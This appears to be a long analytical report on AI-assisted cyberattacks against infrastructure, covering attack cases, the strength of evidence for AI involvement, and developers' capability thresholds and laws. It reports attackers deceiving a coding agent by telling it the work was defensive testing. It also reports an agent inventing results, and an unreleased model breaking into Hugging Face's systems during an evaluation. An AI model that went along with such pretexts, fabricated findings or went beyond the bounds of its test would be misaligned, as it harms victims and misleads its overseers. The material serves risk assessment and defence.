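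Reconnaissance also takes patience, as the months of preparation in Ukraine showed. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, quotes Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos: "AI doesn't have the problem with patience." An agent can go through thousands of dull files overnight and do the same at the next plant, but it cannot speed up the plant's physical processes. If a heating system behaves differently in a hard frost, an intruder who wants to see how must wait for a frost or find old records.

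An attacker who can send commands may still not understand the physical process. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of agents that can already reach a PLC, lists ways in which a valid command can fail to do harm. It may have no bearing on the process, the control program may overwrite it, or its effect may not last. At the water works, an intruder might switch off the well pump, but the PLC would switch it on again when the tank ran low. A model can supply a good deal of textbook hydraulics and chemistry, but it lacks the plant's own numbers, such as how fast a valve closes, and a safe way to learn from mistakes. *CritBench* (2026), a set of tasks for digital substations, divides its tasks similarly. Most of the easier ones involve gathering information, and the harder ones involve changing the physical process or avoiding detection.

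Rehearsal could have saved the Triton attackers in Saudi Arabia from the error that shut the plant down and exposed them. A model can run the code it writes, so it should catch many ordinary programming mistakes. It can also help build a simulation of a plant, but the simulation will be only as accurate as the attacker's data. To find the remaining errors, attackers need equipment or the engineers' own software. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of rented servers loaded with commercial engineering software.

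Those programs also helped the group stay unseen, because it needed no custom malware and its connections could look like an engineer's normal work. Models may be fairly good at avoiding detection. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40 percent of the puzzles on this and similar skills, against about 6 percent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. But in a plant, a clumsy agent may give itself away by stopping equipment, as the ping sweeps did. An attacker who uses a model through a developer's service also leaves a record there, which let Google catalogue cases of misuse. Running an open-weight model on private machines avoids leaving that record.

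### Who gains, and who is acting

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk. Capability uplift lets a person do something they couldn't do before. Throughput uplift lets a person do what they already could, but faster and against more targets. The third kind comes from autonomous systems, in which an agent chooses and takes each step without waiting for a person.

Uplift and autonomy need different tests. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, so assessors measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only search engines and ordinary tools. A test of autonomy needs no person. It can miss a model that works poorly alone but gives excellent advice, while an uplift study can miss an agent that can work without breaks. The Monterrey intrusion involved both uplift and autonomy, since the attacker set the tasks and Claude did much of the work.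 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks in which several agents work together.

A model can improve a novice's odds by a larger factor than a state's, yet give the state more additional successes. In the five-stage example, raising a novice's chance at the hardest stage from 0.02 to 0.2 makes the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed. A state with its own industrial specialists might already have a 0.5 chance at that stage, and so succeed 1 time in 32. Raising that chance to 0.9 improves its overall odds only to about 1 in 18. Over a thousand attempts each, the state gains about 25 successes and the novice about 11. Assessors worry about novices mainly because there are so many more of them than states.

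States stand to gain more from speed. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that state-backed groups are already mapping the control loops of physical plants. A model could shorten the time these groups need to study each new plant.

Meserole reports that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents at many stages of their operations, and that unskilled criminals have profitably sold ransomware written by AI. He considers it an open question who will benefit most, but he expects small operators to suffer, because skilled attackers used to find them not worth the trouble. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that work useful against only one target now takes an attacker "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Those figures are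 surely rhetorical, but he is right that such work now takes less money and time.

Novices will mostly use cheap, publicly available models. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that powerful hacking models were months away from general availability. The same article puts open-source models six to eight months behind those of the leading companies. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that an assessor finds in a restricted model may be available to novices within a year.

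### Does specialist knowledge still protect plants?

The most persuasive argument that a model removes obstacles to an attack starts from how rarely attackers break machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of about forty attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached the equipment. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the refrigeration compressors and destroyed them. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a mistake in the code that checked for its target.

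The article attributes the difference to refrigeration engineering. For years, anyone has been able to send a command to a controller. Many groups would like to wreck a plant, so if wrecked plants are still rare, most of these groups must lack something other than access. Dragos takes a similar view of AI. It has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it finds that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

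ZionSiphon is a weaker example than the article suggests, because the mistake that made it fail was an ordinary programming error, which models are good at fixing. But its sabotage code was also unfinished, which supports the article's point.

According to CBINEWS, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says industrial systems were safe partly because only a few specialists understood them. He thinks this protection is disappearing because attackers can now get that knowledge on demand by having an agent learn the system and do the work. He expects groups a tier below the leading states to gain tools that only those states used to have.

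The Monterrey attack is good evidence for his view. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. While searching the office network, Claude came across a server that connected that network to the plant's systems, recognized what the server was and rated it a valuable target. It then read the vendor's documentation and assembled a list of likely passwords. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that agents in a laboratory have gone further and moved physical equipment in systems they had not seen before.

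People who think the need for plant knowledge still protects against attacks can answer that the Monterrey attack failed at a login page, where none of the passwords worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the plant's systems. Recognizing a gateway also takes much less knowledge of the plant than choosing which valve to open behind it.

An intruder who gets into a plant's systems can usually find the details specific to that plant, because engineers record them in drawings, control programs and operators' screens. CyberAv3ngers, for example, was able to copy project files from the controllers it reached. A person may need days to make sense of such files. If a model can do it in minutes, the plant's unusual features protect it only until the intruder finds the files.

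The dispute hardly matters for the small American water systems that attackers hit in 2026, since most had PLCs on the internet with default or weak passwords. CBINEWS reported in mid-August that there was no evidence the attackers had used AI. Two days later, US agencies warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

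Hultquist seems right that a lack of general knowledge about industrial equipment no longer stops many attackers. They still need to know the particular plant, though this obstacle is shrinking. The part most likely to remain an obstacle is knowing how a process behaves when pushed outside its normal range, which no file records. An attacker might need a lot of that knowledge to wreck a water works' pumps, but needs almost none to shut the works down for an afternoon.

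## Checking the analysis against real attacks

If models mainly save attackers skilled labor, recent intruders should have used AI to reach more targets faster, mostly through familiar weaknesses, and attacks that stop machinery should still be rare. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 broadly fit that prediction. Intruders have used AI against governments, banks and infrastructure companies, but no known case shows AI causing a major outage. Many of the cases are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest, though, because it is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI.

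### Grading the evidence

The best evidence that an attacker used AI comes from the attacker's own tools or accounts. A developer can read what an attacker asked its model to do, and investigators sometimes obtain the attacker's programs. The evidence on the Monterrey intrusion is of this kind because it includes the program that Claude wrote.

Tools can also leave traces in a victim's records. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes the traces of ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and runs it as an agent. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", as Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The word "artex" may appear in file names, or in the label a program sends when it connects to a server. Finding it is good evidence of AI, but its absence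 means little because attackers can easily change the label, and some use reassuring words such as "authorized" instead.

An attack's style or speed is weaker evidence that AI was used. The FBI's signs of an agent include fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords. Speed alone is a poor sign, because ordinary scanning programs are fast too. As an invented example, suppose that 30 percent of attacks use an agent, and that investigators see a sudden burst of activity in 90 percent of those attacks and 45 percent of the others. The chance that an attack with such a burst used an agent is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.315), or 46 percent. Suppose also that investigators see the intruder rewrite each failed request within seconds to suit the error message in 60 percent of attacks with an agent, but in only 5 percent of the others. Based on this sign alone,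 the chance that an attack used an agent is 84 percent. Investigators should therefore publish what the intruder did as well as how fast it happened.

Programming style has a similar problem. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote part of the Polish wiper, and it may well be right. But ordinary programmers now use AI for much of their code, so an AI-like style may show only that the attacker writes software as other programmers do.

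The weakest evidence is a statement by an official or a company that the attacker used AI, with no reason given. Officials may have good evidence that they cannot publish. But victims have a motive to blame AI, because an AI attack sounds less avoidable than one through an unpatched server, and security firms can use the claim to sell their products.

### Intrusions with AI in the attacker's tools

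Anthropic's own records support its account of the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the campaign as the point where AI went from helping attackers to carrying out most of an attack. A group that Anthropic linked with high confidence to the Chinese state built a framework around the company's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. The agent searched networks, exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. It worked on about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

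Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The aim was espionage, and the published account describes no loss of service. The model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but the attack may still have needed people. Someone who does a tenth of the work may still determine whether an attack succeeds by choosing the targets and discarding false results.

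A year later, attackers no longer needed to build such a framework. A Chinese security engineer released ARTEX in the summer of 2026, and it can turn any large language model into a hacking tool, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Criminals have used it since at least August, according to the FBI's first alert, reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The targets included energy, health care and telecoms organizations. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first choosing a target.

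The alert gives few details about harm. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Other attackers compromised a ConnectWise cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Like NotPetya, that attack used one supplier to reach many victims, but the FBI describes only attempted sign-ins and does not describe any services being stopped.

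ARTEX's developer denied responsibility for the crimes and withdrew the program in October, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November. About nine in ten first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and to companies testing their own defenses, so the count is a better measure of the tool's spread than of crime. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

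The European Commission is the best-documented victim whose services stopped. It detected an attack on October 22, 2026, and a spokesperson later said "we can confirm that this was done with AI tools" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). The Commission did not name the tool, but an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, had identified it as ARTEX. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, medical reimbursements and translation. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution. The interruption mostly affected the Commission's own staff.

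An earlier campaign, in July 2026, may have come closer to essential services. According to CBINEWS, attackers used a framework built on open-source agents to launch twelve waves of attacks, with up to eight sub-agents, each with a separate job. They broke into a government website and went on to a government email system, a nuclear safety regulator, technology suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

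CBINEWS credits foreign media reports for this account and names neither the investigators nor the victims. The detail about sub-agents suggests that someone examined the attackers' tools, but it is impossible to judge the evidence without the original investigation. The article describes stolen data and passwords but mentions no outage. This would be the most important case so far if the intruders reached an energy company's plant network, but the article does not say whether they did.

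### Attacks on industrial equipment

On August 19, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, about attackers who were using AI to prepare attacks on PLCs. The advisory says the attackers search the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers and use AI to write scripts from public information about those controllers. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program, and they look like ordinary monitoring tools. The most heavily targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

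The agencies think the attackers are studying the equipment and preparing to disrupt it later. They name no attacker and report no outage. They state plainly that AI generated the scripts, but do not explain how they know. They may have evidence from the attackers' accounts, or they may have judged by the style of the code. Their description of the scripts is specific enough to be stronger evidence than a bare assertion, but weaker than the evidence from Monterrey.

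Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security firm Frenos, told Greig that this activity is the first half of an attack and that the second half is "cheap once the first half is done". He is probably right if the aim is to stop a badly protected controller. To cause lasting damage, an attacker would still need to understand the process, and could learn only part of that from a controller's memory.

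Attacks had already disrupted some American water systems. In July and August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions targeting their PLCs, allegedly by Iranian attackers. Sabin reports that the attackers affected the water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water. This advice is a normal precaution because low pressure can let dirty water seep into the pipes, and it does not mean anyone found contamination. Those towns had a local loss of service, since the water might not be safe to drink untreated.

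These attacks mostly relied on weak passwords, and as of mid-August there was no evidence that they involved AI. The Siemens advisory has since made AI involvement more plausible. It lists water among the targeted sectors, and Sabin writes that the kind of device it describes played a key role in the water attacks. But the advisory does not say that anyone used the AI-generated scripts in those attacks.

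Later commentary does not link AI to the summer attacks either. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, an October 2026 opinion article, Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky argue that advanced AI has made water systems more vulnerable. They had good reason to mention any use of AI in the attacks that they knew of, but they blame the utilities' lack of basic security. For now, the most reasonable reading is that the attackers may have used AI but did not need it.

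The British power plant is an even weaker case. Sabin cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into the plant and that it shut down for four days, with no effect on Britain's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks has medium confidence that the same group attacked the American water systems. He also says key facts are missing, including the type of plant and which devices the hackers reached. It is also unclear whether the intruders stopped the plant or its owner did so as a precaution.

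Sabin's article is about AI making such attacks easier, but nobody in it says the attackers used AI at the British plant. An assessor should therefore leave the plant out of any count of AI-enabled attacks until better evidence appears. Even if the attackers' tools turn out to have used AI, losing one plant for four days would be serious for its owner but barely noticeable to customers, because the grid has reserves for such a loss.

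### The benefits department and other government victims

In late November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution. Regular payments continued, but people could not make claims online, and the department reassigned 1,400 staff to answer phones. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, came back online after six days, while pension and disability services were still offline, according to the news aggregator Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*.

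The government has described AI's role with varying confidence. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the attack's "speed and nature" indicated AI, then said later in the same answer that the government was confirming it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) returned to the more cautious claim that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI tools. The government has not said which agency made this judgment, or whether it thinks AI advised human hackers or ran the attack.

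This is an inference from behavior that the government has not described publicly. "Nature" could refer to something distinctive, such as an intruder adapting to errors within seconds, or to something much less telling. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) also reports that the department's public notice does not mention AI, and that the minister responsible declined to promise full disclosure, partly because details could help future attackers. AI involvement seems more likely than not, given how common the tools had become by November, but the published evidence does not support Burnham's word "confirming".

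Canada made a similar statement on November 30, saying that unauthorized activity in government networks "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. The first target was a system that issues import and export permits, which the government took offline and restored within a few days. The government has published no technical evidence either, so for now this is an assertion.

### How the predicted obstacles held up

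The cases support the claim that AI mainly replaces skilled labor. In the Anthropic case, an agent attacked about thirty organizations with little human direction, and the FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Woodward and Rogoyski find that the campaigns so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations in November that a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks involved no new weaknesses. In these attacks, a model's skill at finding zero-days has apparently mattered less than its ability to try many ordinary weaknesses with little human effort.

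General knowledge of industrial equipment also seems to have become easier to get, as Hultquist predicted. The Siemens advisory describes attackers using AI to turn public information into working scripts. No known case shows whether AI can also supply knowledge of how a particular plant behaves, which is harder to get. The agents in the documented intrusions stole data or tried to gain access, and the attackers who changed the water pressure may not have used AI.

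The model invented results in the campaign that Anthropic reported, and the earlier analysis understated how much such errors could hinder an attack on a plant. An espionage group can check a false finding and discard it. In a plant, an agent that misidentifies a pump could stop the wrong equipment, alert the operators or set off a safety system. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but for some time attackers will probably want a person to check the important steps.

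We can learn much less about stealth from the cases. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre found that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But every known case is one that somebody detected, so the known cases would look noisy even if half of all AI agents went undetected.

Precautionary shutdowns are also important. The European Commission, the DWP and the Canadian government all took services offline themselves, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021. Faster intrusions could make such shutdowns more common, because an operator with three hours to work out what an intruder can reach has more reason to disconnect everything than one with three days.

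### Whether AI has caused a major outage

AI is not known to have caused a major outage of power, water, fuel, health care or payments. The longest interruption with good evidence of AI involvement affected European Commission staff. The DWP attack inconvenienced many more people, but pension and benefit payments continued and the evidence of AI involvement is weaker. The attacks on American water systems affected an essential service more directly, but there is no published evidence that AI was involved.

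People suspected AI in a run of large American outages in November 2026 because the outages began as the FBI was issuing its ARTEX alert. Microsoft's email and office services failed, the aviation authority stopped flights nationwide for hours, and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that investigators found technical causes for several of the incidents, while the full circumstances of others remained unclear. No evidence linked any of the outages to ARTEX. Coincidence is an adequate explanation, since large computer systems fail fairly often without an attacker.

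Under-reporting makes the negative answer less certain, but it affects some kinds of attack more than others. Small intrusions are easy to hide. The FBI's December notice names no victims and gives no number of incidents, although CISA says it has responded to some at critical infrastructure organizations. The Commission confirmed the attack against it four weeks after detecting it, and only after Politico had reported it. A spokesperson explained that publicizing defensive measures could make them less effective. There are therefore surely more AI-assisted intrusions than the public record suggests, perhaps many times more.

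A blackout affecting millions of people cannot be hidden, but its cause can stay secret or unknown. Investigators might blame a faulty update, or identify an attack without noticing that AI helped. Suppose the public has a 50 percent chance of learning of AI's role in any given major outage within a few months. If AI had caused five such outages, the chance that the public knew of none of them would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, assuming that each would come to light independently. The chance would be higher if the same policy of secrecy covered all five. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that AI has not caused a series of major outages, but much weaker evidence that it has not contributed to one.

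Reports can also overstate AI's role. A government that calls an attack AI-enabled because it was fast may be wrong, and people tend to keep using the label even if a later investigation finds an ordinary script. An assessor who counted every such claim would overestimate how much AI has contributed to loss of service, and would still miss many intrusions that nobody reported.

Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services such as energy, water and health care to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Faster reporting would help show how many attacks there are, but it would reveal less about AI's role, because investigators rarely know that on the first day and may need records from the model's developer.

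## Setting the threshold for dangerous cyber ability

AI is not known to have caused a major outage in any attack, but assessors cannot wait for that to happen before deciding how much ability is too much. Developers therefore publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A company that has just finished an expensive model wants to sell it, and would probably find reasons to call almost any test result acceptable. Setting the threshold before the model is finished makes that harder and gives engineers time to build the safeguards before they are needed.

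### From a threat scenario to a threshold

The easiest threshold to apply is the amount of computing power used to train a model, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A developer could instead limit the risk itself, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the model helps cut off a city's water. That would measure what people care about, but nobody can estimate such a chance reliably. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most companies have settled on capability thresholds, which track risk better than computing power does and are easier to measure than a probability. Some instead use outcome thresholds, which name a specific harmful result and rate a model by how much closer it would bring an attacker to that result. The forum suggests using computing power to decide which models need a closer look, then having testers compare each of those with an older reference model.

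The forum recommends deriving a threshold from the worst plausible outcomes, which developers can identify from past disasters such as NotPetya and workshops with security specialists. The developer then writes a scenario that specifies the attacker, the weaknesses the attacker exploits, the steps of the attack and the likely damage. The developer also states its assumptions about the attacker's skills and tools, identifies the steps where a model's help would be necessary or a large advantage, and chooses tests for those steps.

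Suppose a criminal group wants to stop fifty plants like the imaginary water works in the same week, and has two people who can each study an unfamiliar plant in seven days. Suppose also that defenders usually discover this kind of intrusion after 30 days and warn the other utilities. The group then has 60 specialist-days, enough to prepare for eight plants. To prepare for fifty, it could spend no more than 1.2 days on each, so the dangerous ability in this scenario is cutting a specialist's week of study to about a day.

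The developer should set the threshold somewhat lower than that. If new models halve the study time every six months, and testers run the full test that often, a threshold of 2.4 days would give them one round of warning. Testers could measure the ability by giving specialists several mock plants to study, some with the model's help and some without.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A group with four specialists could spend 2.4 days on each plant, so it would need much less help from the model, and a state that assigned twelve people would need none. Because the example states its figures, an assessor can dispute any of them. Published thresholds usually have only a word such as "significant" or "meaningful" where this example has a number. The forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgment about what those words mean, which makes it hard to compare one company's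 decisions with another's.

### What the companies have promised

The table paraphrases the thresholds of seven developers. Every entry except xAI's is based on the wording the Frontier Model Forum listed as current in January 2026. OpenAI still used the same wording in September 2026, but Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so its entry records the earlier approach. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 in February, calling it a voluntary framework, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review. The entry for xAI, now part of SpaceX, comes from the risk management framework it published in August 2025.

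| Developer and level | Threshold in paraphrase | Names infrastructure? | Uplift or autonomy | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | No | Autonomy | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Only as "critical systems" | Autonomy | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
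| Anthropic (earlier policy) | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | No | Both | Further assessment, with no fixed set of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No | Uplift | Tighter security for the model, and a written safety case before general release |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network; automated zero-day attacks on popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch it; widespread economic damage through fraud | No | Mostly autonomy | No release if the model helps significantly toward such an outcome; a halt to development if it would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
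| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Yes | Uplift | Safeguards before release, and a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets well-resourced experts use new strategies against hardened targets | No | Uplift | As for High |
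| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public tools, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | No | Both | No release without adequate safeguards |
| xAI | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited requests | No | Neither | xAI does not release a model that exceeds the limit |

xAI's limit works differently from the others because it measures how well the safeguards hold and says nothing about what the model could do without them. A weak model and a very dangerous one could both pass.

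The other companies mostly worry that a model could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or carry out a whole attack without a person. Nearly all treat discovering zero-days as a major step. Only Microsoft names critical infrastructure in its threshold, and it is also unusual in covering well-resourced experts. The forum notes that most frameworks say little about such attackers, although they may be able to do the most harm. This is a real gap, because in the five-stage attack described earlier, a state gained more additional successes from the same model than a novice did.

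The emphasis on hardened targets is a bigger problem for infrastructure. It makes sense if the aim is to identify a new kind of ability, because many people can already break into a neglected system. But many water utilities run neglected systems, as the 2026 attacks on American ones showed. A model could fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level, and perhaps of its High level too, and still let one person attack hundreds of such plants. The forum raises a version of this problem as an open question when it asks how to count uplift that is small for each attacker but adds up across many novices.

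### Rating GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began treating some of its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists all three models in OpenAI's July release at that rating. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI later compared the July flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training.

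"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for this decision. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff might have spent weeks running a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls. OpenAI had reason to worry about that because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. If the stronger controls had turned out to be unnecessary, OpenAI would have lost some time and money.

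OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, and the company released the model two days later. A model is rated Critical if it meets either of two criteria, one about zero-days and the other about complete attacks.

A model meets the zero-day criterion if it can, without human help, find unknown vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The main evidence comes from OpenAI's own experts, who set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the computer. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or tell it where to look. Astra built a working exploit for each within two days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the contractor Irregular also saw the model attack browsers, phones and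 cloud databases through zero-days.

This is strong evidence that Astra needs no human help. It is less clear that the targets count as "many" or as "critical systems". A browser and a kernel are only two programs, though millions of computers run them, including operators' workstations. Irregular tested more products but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results may differ because the testers defined "hardened" differently, since the industry has not agreed on what good security practice includes. On a strict reading, the published evidence falls slightly short of the zero-day criterion. OpenAI was still right to apply it, because a model that can defeat a current browser and a hardened kernel within days can probably do the same to much of the software that utilities use.

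The criterion for complete attacks requires a model to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets, given only a general goal. At the time of the rating, the closest published evidence was a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular, most of which Astra could solve at least some of the time. Better evidence came three months later from a British government test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. The builders of most such test networks plant a route for the attacker to find, but this one had no planted route, so a model had to find its own. AISI reports that Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, did so in every completed run. The test fits the criterion's requirement for novel strategies well, and its requirement for hardened targets at least moderately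 well.

OpenAI has not said which criterion it considers met. It summarizes the rating in terms of finding and exploiting unknown flaws, so it was probably relying on the zero-day criterion. None of the published evidence for either criterion involves a PLC or a physical process.

Other models soon received the same rating. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, was rated Critical in early November. On November 17, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that both meet the Critical threshold and its statement that they are its most capable models yet for cyber tasks.

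OpenAI's scale has no level above Critical, so assessors can no longer use the rating to show that one of these models is more dangerous than another, or that next year's model is far more dangerous than all of them. OpenAI may address this soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework.

### What the law asks

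No American or European law sets a level of cyber ability that a model may not exceed. The laws define the kind of disaster that developers must plan for, and mostly leave developers to set the thresholds.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The cyber part of this definition covers only cyberattacks that the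 model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

That last condition excludes many cases. A person who used a model as an adviser while wrecking a city's waterworks would probably fall outside the cyber part of the definition, however much the model helped. An intrusion like the one in Monterrey might too, because a person directed it. Most local outages would also be too small to count.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature originally passed a bill with its own definition of critical harm, but amendments in 2026 largely aligned the law with California's, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

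The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what a utility would worry about. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks. One is cyber offense, which the code describes as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. This covers models that make attacks much easier for newcomers or greatly increase the damage an attacker can do, so it includes both uplift and autonomy. If a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer must send the authorities a first report within two days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the AI Act still applies to it.

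Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A scale that stops at Critical would not meet this requirement for a model that has already reached Critical. For legal purposes, OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the California law and the European code and partly overlaps with its older framework.

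Companies and legislators also differ on how large a disaster has to be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage. If a model carried out a similar attack by itself, the damage could be well above California's limit but far below OpenAI's.

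### Skills and services

None of the thresholds specifies how many people would lose water or power, or for how long. A utility operator could reasonably object that they measure the wrong thing. Finding a flaw in a browser takes different skills from stopping a pump and keeping it stopped, and Astra received its rating without demonstrating that it could disable a pump in this way.

Developers have a good practical reason to measure skills, because they can test a model's abilities before release, while the harm it does later depends on who uses it and how well each utility has protected itself. The same model would do much more damage in a country that had left default passwords in place than in one that had changed them. The scenarios behind a threshold are supposed to link skills to real harm. OpenAI used scenarios of catastrophic misuse, including the disruption of industrial control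 systems, to guide what Astra's safeguards should prevent. But it reports no test of how well Astra could disrupt those systems.

The complaint therefore seems largely right about plants but not about office networks. A Critical rating is good evidence that a model could help an attacker get into a utility's computers. Such a break-in can be enough to interrupt a service, as when Colonial Pipeline shut itself down. The rating is weak evidence about what the model could do to plant equipment. Developers could improve it by adding a threshold based on outcomes, such as whether the model can stop an unfamiliar simulated plant for longer than its reserves last.

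*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, also calls the High level vague and objects that it requires "automating" an operation, since a model might make human attackers far more effective before it could replace them. ARTEX has done roughly that, with people still choosing the targets. The critique describes the Critical level as extremely high. That was a fair reading in 2025, but OpenAI had a model at that level less than a year and a half later.

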